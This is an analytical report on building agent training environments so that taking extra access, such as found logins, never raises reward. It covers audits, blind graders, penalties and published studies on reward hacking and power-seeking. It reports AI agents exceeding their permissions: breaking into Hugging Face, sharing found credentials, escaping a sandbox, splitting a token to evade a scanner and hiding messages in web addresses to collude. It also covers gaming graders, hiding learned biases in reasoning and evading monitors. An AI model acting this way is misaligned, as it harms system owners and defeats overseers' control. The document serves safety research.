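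The agent's stated reasons are poor evidence for an audit. *Do models say what they learn?* reports training a 7-billion-parameter model to approve loans according to a simple bias, such as accepting every Canadian applicant. The model learned the bias but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. The audit should therefore rely on logins, payments and messages that the environment records outside the agent's control.

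Monitoring a model's reasoning can still alert people to problems, as long as the reasoning does not affect the reward. OpenAI found that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved these monitors with hindsight, so they might do less well on a new kind of attack. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

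Keeping the two kinds of information apart also takes care. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), published by Redwood Research, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. It was at least the second such incident at the company. A designer who plans to hide balances and contacts from a grader should check a sample of real episodes to see what the grader received.

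OpenAI says that the graders it is expanding to deal with broken tasks assess "not only whether a task was completed, but how". It does not specify whether one grader would judge both the result and the model's conduct, or what evidence the grader would use. If one grader does both, OpenAI will need to check that the grader never treats a clever break-in as a sign of skill.

### When the relationship is part of the result

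An agent's side gains can be part of what its employer wanted. A company that holds a conference every year may value a good relationship with the hotel manager more than a small saving on this year's room. A grader that can't see the relationship gives no credit for it. The problem is worse in sales or fundraising, where much of the work is building contacts. A grader that is shown only this month's contracts would teach an agent to neglect everyone who might sign next month.

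A designer can make the relationship part of the task. The brief might ask for a discount in the company's name and an introduction to its events team, and the agent would report both on the form the grader reads. The grader could then give credit for these two items again, so the audit should check that the discount and the contact belong to the company and do not depend on an account that only the agent controls.

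Blinding the grader also hides damage to relationships. An agent that threatens the hotel manager with bad reviews until the price drops may score higher than one that asks politely, because the grader sees only the price. The auditor can catch some of this damage by reading the messages. In a simulated environment, the designer can also ask the model playing the manager whether it would take another booking from the same company.

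## How much realism is lost, and does the loss change what a model learns?

In most experiments, agents trained on simulated services do about as well on real tasks as agents trained on the real services. Removing temptations from training matters more than simulating the services. An agent that never encountered an exposed credential in training has had no practice in leaving one alone, and if a faulty environment then rewards it for taking one, nothing else in its training counteracts that reward. An agent that can tell its surroundings are artificial may also learn to behave well only in artificial surroundings.

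Each of the five design choices makes tasks less realistic in its own way, but researchers have few agreed ways to measure the loss. In the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) divide environment quality into correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity, and conclude that only correctness has well-established evaluation methods. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) points out that robotics has long had ways to handle differences between a simulator and the world, and argues that ignoring such differences for language-model agents leaves critical weaknesses unmeasured.

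For acquired influence, a developer could measure realism in separate parts:

| Part | What to measure | Example from the venue task |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Scores on real services after simulated training, compared with scores after real training | Can the agent book a room on a live website? |
| Recognition | How often the model can tell a training task from real work | Does the agent suspect that the hotel manager is a program? |
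| Temptation | How often useful access outside the grant lies within reach, compared with real work | Does an old email ever contain a login? |

### Searching without a search engine

Search is a convenient test of skill because a developer can replace the live search engine without changing the rest of the training. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions using a language model in place of Google. They first trained this model on real search results, sorted by whether each contained enough information to answer the query. They could then make it write bad results instead of good ones by changing "useful" to "noisy" in its prompt. The prompt also included the question and its correct answer, so that the model could write useful results on subjects it knew little about.

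The team made the results gradually worse as training went on. At step *i* of *m*, the chance of a noisy result was

chance = starting chance + (4^(*i*/*m*) − 1) ÷ 3 × (final chance − starting chance)

Halfway through training, the chance had moved only a third of the way towards its final value, so the agent could learn the basics from good results and see most of the bad ones late in training.

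Every agent was then allowed to use live Google search in the tests. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters, averaged over seven sets of questions:

| Search engine during training | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.8% |
| Simulated by a 3-billion-parameter model | 30.5% |
| Simulated by a 7-billion-parameter model | 33.5% |
| Simulated by a 14-billion-parameter model | 34.5% |
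| The same, with the chance of noise fixed at one half | 32.6% |
| Google | 32.8% |

The largest simulator beat Google only when the search results it returned became worse over time. With a fixed chance of noise, it did about as well as Google, so its advantage seems to come from controlling the difficulty of the task.

Later results are less favourable to *ZeroSearch*, but not to simulation in general. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. *ZeroSearch* averaged 39.9%, while ASearcher, an agent trained on the live web, averaged 54.6%. *SearchGym*'s own agent did best, at 58.6%, after training in an invented world with about 41,000 questions and about 3,600 fictional people, organisations and other entities, each with its own page. Because the facts are made up, a model cannot answer the questions from memory. The team also removed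 any link to a page that fewer than 5 of 15 trial searches found.

The 15-point gap between *ZeroSearch* and ASearcher is weak evidence against simulated search, because the two methods differ in other ways. A third method, Search-R1, averaged 52.6% with one reinforcement learning algorithm and 39.7% with another, although both versions trained on the same stored copy of Wikipedia. ASearcher did slightly better after training on stored pages (56.6%) than on the live web. These seven tests used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which may favour agents that trained on one. But Zhang and colleagues also tested harder research questions with live web search. Across nine benchmarks in all, their agent beat the web-trained ASearcher by an average of 10.6% in relative terms.

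*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison. It trained a search agent twice with identical settings, once on a local collection of Wikipedia pages and once on live Google search. The agent trained on live search was 1.88% more accurate, but local training was about 13 times faster. Each run made only one pass through the training data, so longer training might change the gap.

Most of these teams wanted to save money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a training run with 720,000 live searches costs more than $500, a small sum for a large AI company. The finding that agents can learn to search well without the internet is still useful to a company that cuts off access for safety, as OpenAI has.

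### A simulated shop, household and website

A shop or an office is harder to simulate than a search engine, because the simulator must track everything the agent has changed. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamGym, a system that simulates such settings with a language model. The model predicts what follows each action and whether the agent has succeeded, reasoning from the episode so far and from similar recorded episodes. It also writes new tasks, favouring variations on tasks the agent completes about half the time.

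The success rates below are for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The simulator learned from recorded episodes, so the method needs some real data even where the agent took no steps in the real environment.

| Tasks | 80,000 real steps | Simulation only | Simulation, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 68.3% | 72.1% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 79.8% | 71.0% | 82.4% |
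| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 6.1% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

The team compared training in simulation alone with training in the original environment, using three models and two training methods. Simulation alone did better in two of six cases on WebShop, none on ALFWorld and all six on WebArena-Lite. The WebArena-Lite result is less impressive than it looks, because success rates after simulated training were only 9.1% to 14.5%. The original websites are also hard to reset and to run in large numbers, which makes them a poor place to train.

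Simulation followed by 5,000 real steps did better than 80,000 real steps in 15 of the 18 comparisons. A designer worried about side gains could therefore do most of the training where there are no real accounts or real people, and concentrate monitoring on the short period with live services.

### Equal scores can hide different habits

Two agents with similar scores may have learned to work in different ways. The Qwen Team at Alibaba trained a language model on more than 10 million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds of environment, including command lines, phones and search engines. The simulator, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), can deliberately return partial results, so that an agent must take extra steps to get the complete information. Real environments rarely present such obstacles.

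The Qwen Team used a simulator to prepare agents for cases that training in real environments seldom covers, and it reports larger gains than from real environments alone. But if an agent learns in the simulator to open more pages and emails, it is also more likely to come across a password. A simulator could therefore change how often an agent later finds extra access, even if the simulator contains none.

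Simulators also tend to leave out clutter. DreamGym gives the agent a clean list of the items on a web page and drops the page's headers and code. Chen and colleagues argue that training does not need perfect realism as long as the experience is varied, informative and consistent about cause and effect. Their results on shopping mostly support this. But dropping a page's code also drops any password left in it. That removes the temptation to use the password, though it might not change the agent's score.

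### Can the model tell that it is in training?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that can similarly recognise artificial training environments could learn a conditional habit, such as leaving logins alone in artificial offices and taking them in real ones. If it always recognises the artificial offices, rewards in training cannot correct what it would do in a real one.

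Reinforcement learning can teach a model to change its behavior in response to quite small cues. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to please simulated users. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to answers that encouraged something harmful or flattered their opinions. The other half gave more sensible ratings. In two of the three environments, a model could tell the users apart only by how they wrote. One model told an aspiring fashion model, who wanted approval, to take up smoking to stay thin, but gave an exhausted new parent careful advice about stress.

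An agent might learn to recognise a simulated office in a similar way, perhaps from stilted emails or a hotel manager who answers within a second. Eshuijs and colleagues did not test this. Sun and colleagues noticed that search results from a model that was only prompted differed in style from real ones. They trained the 14-billion-parameter simulator on real results to reduce this difference, which raised the agent's average score from 31.5% to 34.5%.

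OpenAI's agents have acted on beliefs about how they would be scored, and in one case spent days working to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI counts this as a failed case of *metagaming*, its term for explicit reasoning about training or evaluation mechanisms in order to maximise reward. An agent's beliefs about its situation can therefore affect its behaviour even when they are wrong. OpenAI found little sign that the agents' attempts to mislead automated graders extended to human reviewers.

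The setting can greatly change how a model behaves. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. Some of those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, so the drop may have little to do with whether the model recognises a test. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a rate measured in a bare research environment will hold in a product.

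Training can correct a conditional habit if the model sometimes misjudges its surroundings. Suppose an agent takes a login only when it believes the work is real, and the grader reliably marks it down for this. If the agent recognises 99% of training tasks as artificial, a million tasks still include about 10,000 in which it may take the login and lose points. If it recognises all of them, it never takes the login in training and the habit is never penalised. The agent also needs to be unsure in some of these tasks, so that its attempts differ. If all four attempts at a task take the login, they score alike and the group formula gives no training signal. The designer therefore needs a good supply of tasks that the model cannot reliably recognise as artificial, but not every environment has to be convincing.

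Telling the agent that its surroundings are simulated avoids deceiving it but creates another risk. The agent might learn that breaking into systems is harmless in a simulation, then mistake a real system for a simulated one, perhaps in a misconfigured test like those Anthropic disclosed. It is safer to teach the agent that the same permissions apply to real and simulated systems.

OpenAI has not said whether it leads agents in its offline world to believe they are on the real internet. Pearl notes that OpenAI's announcement contains *canary strings*, unusual runs of characters that help developers filter a document out of training data. Pearl takes this as a hint that OpenAI does not want future models to know too much about the setup.

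### Should training include temptation?

The argument for removing temptation is that training cannot reinforce a theft that never happens. Eshuijs and colleagues give this some support. They found that *on-policy* training, in which a model learns only from its own attempts, preserved some of the caution from earlier safety training. Training on attempts from elsewhere can bypass that protection. If a cautious model rarely tries to take a login, training has few thefts to reinforce. Planting logins creates more chances for theft, and if the audit misses too many thefts, training will teach the model to steal logins.

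The opposing argument is that a model can't learn to leave exposed credentials alone if it never encounters one. Its caution may hold only because nothing has tested it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes temptations that the company's tests before internal release had missed. OpenAI told a model built for very long tasks to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark it was working on asked for results on the public site GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them to GitHub. In another task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked an access token, the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces later.

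Earlier OpenAI models usually stopped when they hit such a barrier. A company that had tested only those models might have thought the barrier was enough.

OpenAI paused internal access to the long-running model and built new evaluations from these failures. It reports that improving the model's results on them made its behaviour safer in actual use. This is evidence for using realistic temptations, but OpenAI gives no figures and made other changes at the same time. For example, it found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. A login found in the first minute of a short task may therefore be a poor substitute for one found hours after the agent read the rules.

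In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was developing environments to teach models to stay within their original task and permissions when they encounter exposed credentials, new tools or persuasive peers, and others to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Both match failures in July, when one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them, and another treated a peer's "GO" as permission. OpenAI reported no results for the new environments in the announcement, so it does not settle the dispute.

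The value of planted logins depends on how often the model would take them. If it takes a found login in 1% of attempts, the chance that a group of four attempts includes at least one theft is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

so 10,000 such groups would provide about 390 lessons. If the model never takes one, the planted logins teach nothing, and removing them would have cost nothing. But the designer can find out which case applies only by leaving a login within reach.

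The planted login also has to work. If the logins an agent finds in training never open anything, it may learn that they are useless, which gives it no reason to leave a working one alone in a later job. In the venue task, the login should open the simulated booking system and lead to a better room, and the audit should then take off more points than the room adds. A simulator like the Qwen Team's could make this fairly easy to set up, because it accepts written instructions for each episode. One of the team's examples makes a software installation fail for lack of disk space. A designer could instruct the simulator to put an administrator's login in the third email, and have another model play a colleague who urges the agent to use it.

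The case for planting temptations is strong where the designer controls the records and can catch most thefts. It is safer to remove access that the designer cannot monitor. Removing it leaves gaps in what the agent has practised, but a poorly audited temptation could strengthen the habit of stealing.

### Habits that spread between environments

Habits can also carry over from one environment to another, which is how OpenAI explains its agents' unauthorised communication. In an example the company calls highly representative, an agent hides a message in a web address, giving its answer to question 12 and asking for the answer to question 19. If OpenAI is right, agents learned to communicate in multi-agent training, where it was harmless, and then used this to cheat elsewhere. But OpenAI based this explanation on a review of past records, and it reports no comparison with a model trained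 without multi-agent training.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and co-workers, 2025) studied the spread of bad habits more directly. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, it found that reward hacking in the company's real training environments caused broader misalignment in both safety tests and realistic agent tasks. They also cite earlier experiments by Denison and co-workers (2024), in which models trained on easy hacks went on to more serious ones, such as tampering with their own reward, despite standard safety training.

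MacDiarmid and co-workers found remedies that worked, including more varied safety training and *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions openly allow the shortcut, so that a model using it is not practising disobedience. Designers might try inoculation prompting when they know an environment has a loophole they cannot yet close. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that both studies used closed models and published few details of the training, which makes it hard to tell how far the findings apply to other models.

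Their own experiments show how much the environment matters. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its answers to gameable users were than those to other users. They then calculated the correlation between this gap and model size. A correlation of +1 would mean that larger models always had larger gaps, and −1 that they always had smaller ones.

| Environment | How the model could identify gameable users | Correlation between size and gap |
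|---|---|---|
| Life coach, discussing personal problems | The prompt described their character | −0.84 |
| General chatbot, advising on a harmful new habit | Writing style | +0.81 |
| General chatbot, discussing politics | Writing style | +0.72 |

Larger models appeared safer in the life coach environment but less safe in the general chatbot environment, so a developer's conclusion about model size would depend on which one they tried. Further experiments traced the reversal to features such as the role the model played and how openly the prompt signalled that a user was gameable. Most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would turn harmful. The models were small (at most 14 billion parameters) and had no credentials to take, so the exact correlations may not carry over to current agents.

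In the life-coach environment, safe answers could also earn high ratings, and the larger models mostly found them. This suggests that designers should make it possible for permitted work to score as well as taking extra access does. For example, an agent that can reach a top score by making a booking without extra access has much less to gain from acquiring a login.

### What one bad environment can undo

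A single faulty environment can do the most damage when the designer has removed the temptations from all the others. Suppose a training programme has 100 environments with equal numbers of episodes, and the designer has removed every spare login from 99 of them but missed one in the last, where taking the login raises the score. If one attempt in a group of four takes it and the others score alike, that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73. Everything the agent learns from reward about taking logins comes from that one environment.

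Now suppose some of the other environments contain planted logins, and an audit catches 90% of the thefts and scores those attempts below the rest of the group. Taking a login there has an average advantage of −1.39. If the agent takes found logins equally often everywhere, two such environments are enough to outweigh the faulty one.

This protection fails if the agent can tell the environments apart, because it can then learn to take logins only in the faulty one. Its behavior in a later job will depend on which environment the job resembles. Chen and colleagues found that skills learned in their simulated shop carried over to other websites but much less well to household tasks. If habits spread in a similar way, a real job with a deadline, a missing permission and a password in an old email may lead the agent to do what it learned in the faulty environment. Planted temptations should therefore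 copy the conditions in which agents have broken rules before, including broken tools, tasks with no permitted solution and many hours of work.

Earlier safety training may also fail suddenly. In the life-coach environment, one 4-billion-parameter model, trained on only 600 prompts, showed no increase in harmful treatment of gameable users during the first half of training. A developer who checked it at the halfway point would have found nothing wrong. The gap then rose sharply and ended larger than in two smaller models from the same family.

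Repairing the environment stops further reinforcement but does not remove what the model has already learned. The developer may have to train against the habit or return to an earlier saved version. After the July attack, OpenAI quarantined the weights (the learned numbers) of the model mainly responsible.

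## How can a designer test whether acquired influence still pays?

The most direct test is to run a task with and without the extra access and compare the scores. Two published benchmarks offer simpler tests. One counts what an agent takes beyond the minimum a task needs, and the other checks whether an agent takes a shortcut more often when the shortcut helps. Both measure what a model tends to do, which can differ from what an environment rewards. For example, a model may ignore an available login because it has not yet discovered that taking it would raise its score.

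### Counting what the agent takes beyond the minimum

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put language models in charge of a Linux computer inside a sandbox. They measured power-seeking in three steps:

1. Define the minimum resources and permissions that each task requires.
2. Flag the agent only if it goes beyond that minimum. If the task requires higher privileges, obtaining them is fine.
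3. Measure the gap between what the agent acquired and what it needed.

In one task, an agent must create a user called "auditor" who can only read the log files. An agent that also gives itself full control of the machine has taken more access than the task requires.

The team tested seven models under four conditions, with or without each of two warnings. One warning said that the agent would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and the other said that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Each model completed ten runs of ten tasks under each condition, for 2,800 tasks in all. The ten tasks in a run shared one machine and one conversation, so an agent could keep access from one task and use it in the next.

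A language model acting as judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers examined all 51 and decided that 11 were harmless. The team then corrected the rates for the judge's errors:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

Specificity is the share of harmless tasks that the judge correctly passes, here 2,749 of 2,760, or 99.6%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, which the team put at 100%. The corrected rate is about 1.4% overall. It ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models between 0.28% and 1.54%. The team thinks confusion inflated Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, because its instructions named later tasks and it sometimes started on them unasked.

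The estimate of sensitivity is the weak point. The reviewers checked 51 unflagged tasks, then some more, and found no missed cases, so the team assumed that there were none among all 2,749 unflagged tasks. But if 5% of those tasks had contained one, a random sample of 51 would still have included none of them about 7% of the time, and the total number of real cases would have been about 177 instead of 40. The extra checks make such a large error less likely, but the team does not say how many there were.

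The team also ran a *positive control*, a test in which the right answer is known to be yes. It told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to persist when asked to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge can therefore recognise blatant power-seeking, but an agent that quietly keeps one unnecessary permission is harder to spot. The team had also tuned its judges not to flag unneeded administrator commands where using them is standard practice. A designer worried about side gains should count those commands too, perhaps separately.

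For the venue task, the narrow sandbox's list of allowed tools, files and addresses can serve as the minimum. The designer gives the agent somewhat wider access and checks the booking system's records for any use of the administrator's login by the agent. A program can do that check without a judge.

### Changing whether the access is useful

Counting excess access doesn't show why the agent took it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied whether a shortcut helped with the task while keeping the agent's permission the same. In one of its seven tasks, a team is running out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team, a transfer that normally needs the finance department's approval.

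Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 attempts. Programs checked the final state of the environment, such as whether the credits had moved, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account. Models took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. Four of the versions matter most here:

| Shortcut | Official route | Attempts that took the shortcut |
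|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Open | 4 of 210 (1.9%) |
| Permitted and useful | Open | 17 of 210 (8.1%) |
| Permitted but useless | Open | 1 of 210 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 of 210 (17.6%) |

When the models were allowed to take the shortcut, they took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped. This suggests that they mostly took it because it helped, rather than out of curiosity or habit. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

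However, a permitted shortcut is not strictly a side gain, and the study included no version where the shortcut was both forbidden and useless. Such a version could have lowered the rate of shortcut use by at most 1.9 points, because so few attempts took the shortcut when it was forbidden. A designer who wants to study forbidden logins this way will need many more attempts or a stronger temptation.

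Blocking the official route had the largest effect, which fits OpenAI's experience with impossible tasks. In a smaller follow-up, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts when the official route was blocked, but in 4 of 18 when they could complete the task by reporting the obstacle. A reminder to report obstacles, or a clear statement of the rule in the prompt, worked equally well.

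The same two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in the main experiment, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. A designer should therefore test the model they plan to train, since results from another model may not predict its behavior well.

Programs can also raise false alarms. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases, they found three that did not look like shortcuts. In two of them, the detector had apparently misclassified a command that read a file as one that wrote to it.

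In the venue task, the designer could create two versions that both forbid using other people's logins and differ only in what the administrator's login shows. In one version, it shows rooms that are missing from the public page. In the other, it shows the same calendar as the public page. If the agent can learn what the login shows before taking it, but takes it equally often in both versions, the login's usefulness is probably not why the agent takes it.

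### What an environment rewards

To learn what an environment rewards, the designer has to examine the scores, because an agent's behaviour can lag behind its rewards. The agent may not yet have discovered a login that would raise its reward, or it may keep collecting logins after they have stopped being useful, like the agent that collected keys it no longer needed.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) ran this kind of search on 49 programming tasks by having a model try to write faulty code that would still pass the tests. The tests accepted faulty code from Claude Sonnet 4 on 22.4% of the tasks, and from the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. The tasks were the same, so the difference came from the model. A designer who finds no way to use a login to raise the reward should therefore repeat the search with a stronger model.

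Rajan's results also show how a comparison of scores can mislead. Across 134 submissions to a public leaderboard, models passed the tasks that accepted faulty code 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of the gap arose because these were tasks that a model could pass at all, honestly or not, rather than because models benefited from weak tests.

### Which attempts training reinforces

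A designer can check whether training is currently reinforcing attempts that include an acquisition. Suppose an agent attempts the venue task eight times. Three attempts take the login and score 80, and the other five make the plain booking and score 70. The average is

(3 × 80 + 5 × 70) ÷ 8 = 73.75

Some trainers use only the difference from the average, without dividing by the standard deviation. The three attempts that took the login then get an advantage of +6.25 each, and the others get −3.75 each. With the division, the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77. Either way, training reinforces the attempts that took the login.

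One group proves little, so a full reinforcement check covers many:

1. Freeze the model and run a large set of tasks, with a group of attempts at each.
2. Use the environment's records to mark every attempt that acquired something beyond its grant.
3. Calculate each attempt's advantage exactly as training would, including any charges.
4. Add up the advantages of the marked attempts. A positive total means that, overall, training is reinforcing these attempts.

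Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used a similar sum to study cheating on programming and arithmetic tasks. They calculated it from each run's starting point, before training. In 33 of 39 runs, its sign correctly predicted whether training would suppress the cheating. The size of the sum was less useful, because a method that improved it did worse in training. These experiments used small models and involved no extra access, but they suggest the sign is informative.

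The report on the Hugging Face incident by OpenAI does not compare the average scores of training attempts with and without out-of-bounds probing.

### Taking the gain away and running the task again

A gap in scores does not prove that the login caused it. Suppose the AI read every email in only three of the eight attempts. In those three, it found a better offer in one email and the administrator's login in another. The offer added 10 points and the login added nothing, but the scores are again 80 and 70, so the reinforcement check gives the same positive total.

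Training handles this case better than the check does. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that in large groups, the credit GRPO gives each step is proportional, on average, to how much that step adds to the chance of success. A useless login would therefore gain no credit on average from appearing in good attempts. The designer's total is still positive because those attempts were already doing better when they took the login.

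The check can also understate the benefit of extra access, because agents often seek it when they are struggling. In *SysAdmin*, power-seeking occurred in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. In *Instrumental Choices*, 74 of the 83 clear shortcuts followed an attempt at the official route. Suppose struggling agents would score 60 without the login and 70 with it, while other agents score 70 without it. If the struggling agents all take the login, every attempt scores 70 and the check finds no difference, although the login raised those agents' scores by 10 points.

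A *confiscation test* would separate the effect of the login from the quality of the attempt. This is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Find attempts in which the agent took the login. Save the environment and the agent's text just before it did so, and again just after.
2. From the later point, continue several times with the login working and several times with it disabled.
3. From the earlier point, continue several times with the login removed from the environment.
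4. Have the same grader score every continuation, leaving out any charge for the login, and compare the averages.

With the venue figures, and a grader that cannot see the login, the results would be:

| Continuation | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the login and keeps it | 80 |
| The agent takes the login, but it stops working at once | 68 |
| The login was never there | 70 |

Using the login adds 12 points, the difference between 80 and 68. In both of those cases, the effort of getting the login lowered the score by 2 points, so taking it raises the score by 10 points overall, from 70 to 80. If the thorough attempts had succeeded because of the offer in the other email, they would have scored about 80 in all three cases.

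The designer has to disable the login before the agent uses it, because an agent that has already seen the real calendar keeps that information. An agent may also waste effort on a login that has stopped working, which would make the login look more valuable than it is. The runs that never had the login avoid this problem, so they better show whether taking it raises the reward.

The number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary. If their standard deviation is 8 points, the difference in mean scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points with 16 runs of each kind. That is enough to detect a gain of 10 points but not a loss of 2. With 128 runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 1 point.

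Developers already have many of the tools for this test. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training environments for office tasks that store all their data locally and can be reset to a fixed starting state. Cheng and colleagues describe a training method, GiGPO, that compares steps taken from the same state. But GiGPO compares only the steps the agent happened to take, and it does not remove anything the agent gained.

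Xiaomi also intervenes during training, but it removes the reward and leaves the gain in place. When its grader confirms that an attempt cheated, the system sets that attempt's reward to zero and recalculates the group's advantages. If every other attempt failed and also scored zero, all the advantages are zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the cheating. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if the only attempts that pass are cheats, giving them the same reward as a failure removes the incentive to cheat, and only a lower reward discourages cheating.

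### The venue task with three safeguards

Suppose the designer now combines three safeguards. The environment takes everything back at the end of the episode, the grader sees only the booking, and the agent loses 12 points for taking the login, even if it gives the login up later.

| Safeguards in place | Score with the login | Plain booking | Gain within the episode | Gain in a later episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
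| None | 83 | 70 | +13 | +5 |
| Return | 83 | 70 | +13 | 0 |
| Return and blind grader | 80 | 70 | +10 | 0 |
| Return, blind grader and charge of 12 | 68 | 70 | −2 | 0 |

The charge turns a 10-point gain into a 2-point loss. If three of eight attempts take the login, the average reward is now 69.25, so those three get an advantage of −1.25 and the other five get +0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.29 and +0.77, which are the same values as before the charge with their signs reversed.

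The designer can test each safeguard separately:

- **Return:** Run a second episode after one in which the agent took the login, and another after a plain booking. Both should average 70. An average of 75 after the login means that it still works.
- **Blind grader:** Collect pairs of equally good bookings, one made with the login and one without, and submit them exactly as the agent wrote them. If the first kind averages 3 points more, something in the submission is revealing the login to the grader and earning credit for it.
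- **Charge:** Have a script take the login in many different ways and count how often the meter records it.

Once the score includes the charge, the confiscation test can't show by itself whether taking the login raises the score. An agent that keeps the login scores 68, and one whose login stops working at once scores 56, because it is charged for a login it can't use. This 12-point difference shows that the login is still useful to an agent that has already been charged for it. To tell whether taking the login raises the score, the designer has to compare 68 with 70, the score of an agent that never takes it.

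### When the meter is wrong

The 2-point margin leaves little room for error. Suppose the meter misses a share *m* of the logins that agents take, and wrongly charges a share *f* of plain bookings. The average gain from taking the login is

(68 + 12*m*) − (70 − 12*f*) = 12(*m* + *f*) − 2

Acquiring influence raises the reward on average once the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to more than one in six. False alarms matter as much as misses because they lower the score for good behaviour.

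In the group of eight, training again reinforces attempts that took the login if the meter misses just one of the three. The scores are then 80, 68, 68 and five 70s, with an average of 70.75. The missed attempt gets an advantage of +9.25 and the two caught attempts get −2.75 each, for a total of +3.75.

If only one attempt in each group takes the login and the others all score alike, dividing by the standard deviation can raise the limit on misses to one half, as with any charge. But when scores vary widely for other reasons, the limit is closer to one sixth, which is the safer figure to plan for.

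Measuring the miss rate takes many trials. If the script takes the login 100 times and the meter misses 10, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 17%, which is too uncertain to rule out a net gain in reward. The script also has to try unusual methods, such as copying the calendar through another person's account, because a meter may detect every obvious theft but miss all the others.

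The miss rate is also likely to rise during training, because an agent that takes the login unnoticed earns more than one that gets caught. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that more training can make an agent better at evading its monitor and so less safe. If the meter makes no false charges and misses 10% of logins, an agent loses an average of 0.8 points by taking one. If the agent learns to avoid detection 20% of the time, it gains an average of 0.4 points instead.

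A designer needs to repeat these tests as the model improves. Before training, Xiaomi had a model search its environments for weaknesses and fixed what it found until the model could find no more. Xiaomi still audited attempts throughout training, since the agent might discover new weaknesses. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also reports an audit before training, followed by 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the run. Checks may need to start earlier when the agent makes more attempts per task, because *SimHack* (2026) found that this can make cheating take hold sooner.

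If running thorough checks on every attempt is impractical, the designer can start where a missed login would receive the most reinforcement. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, this was in groups where few attempts passed, because a lone success scores far above its group's average. On one set of programming tasks, checking those groups first reduced cheating to nearly zero within about ten training steps. Checking groups in random order, with the same penalty and the same rule for how many passing attempts to check, left cheating at 36–52% late in training. For the venue task, the designer would first check groups in which only one or two attempts found a much better room than the rest.
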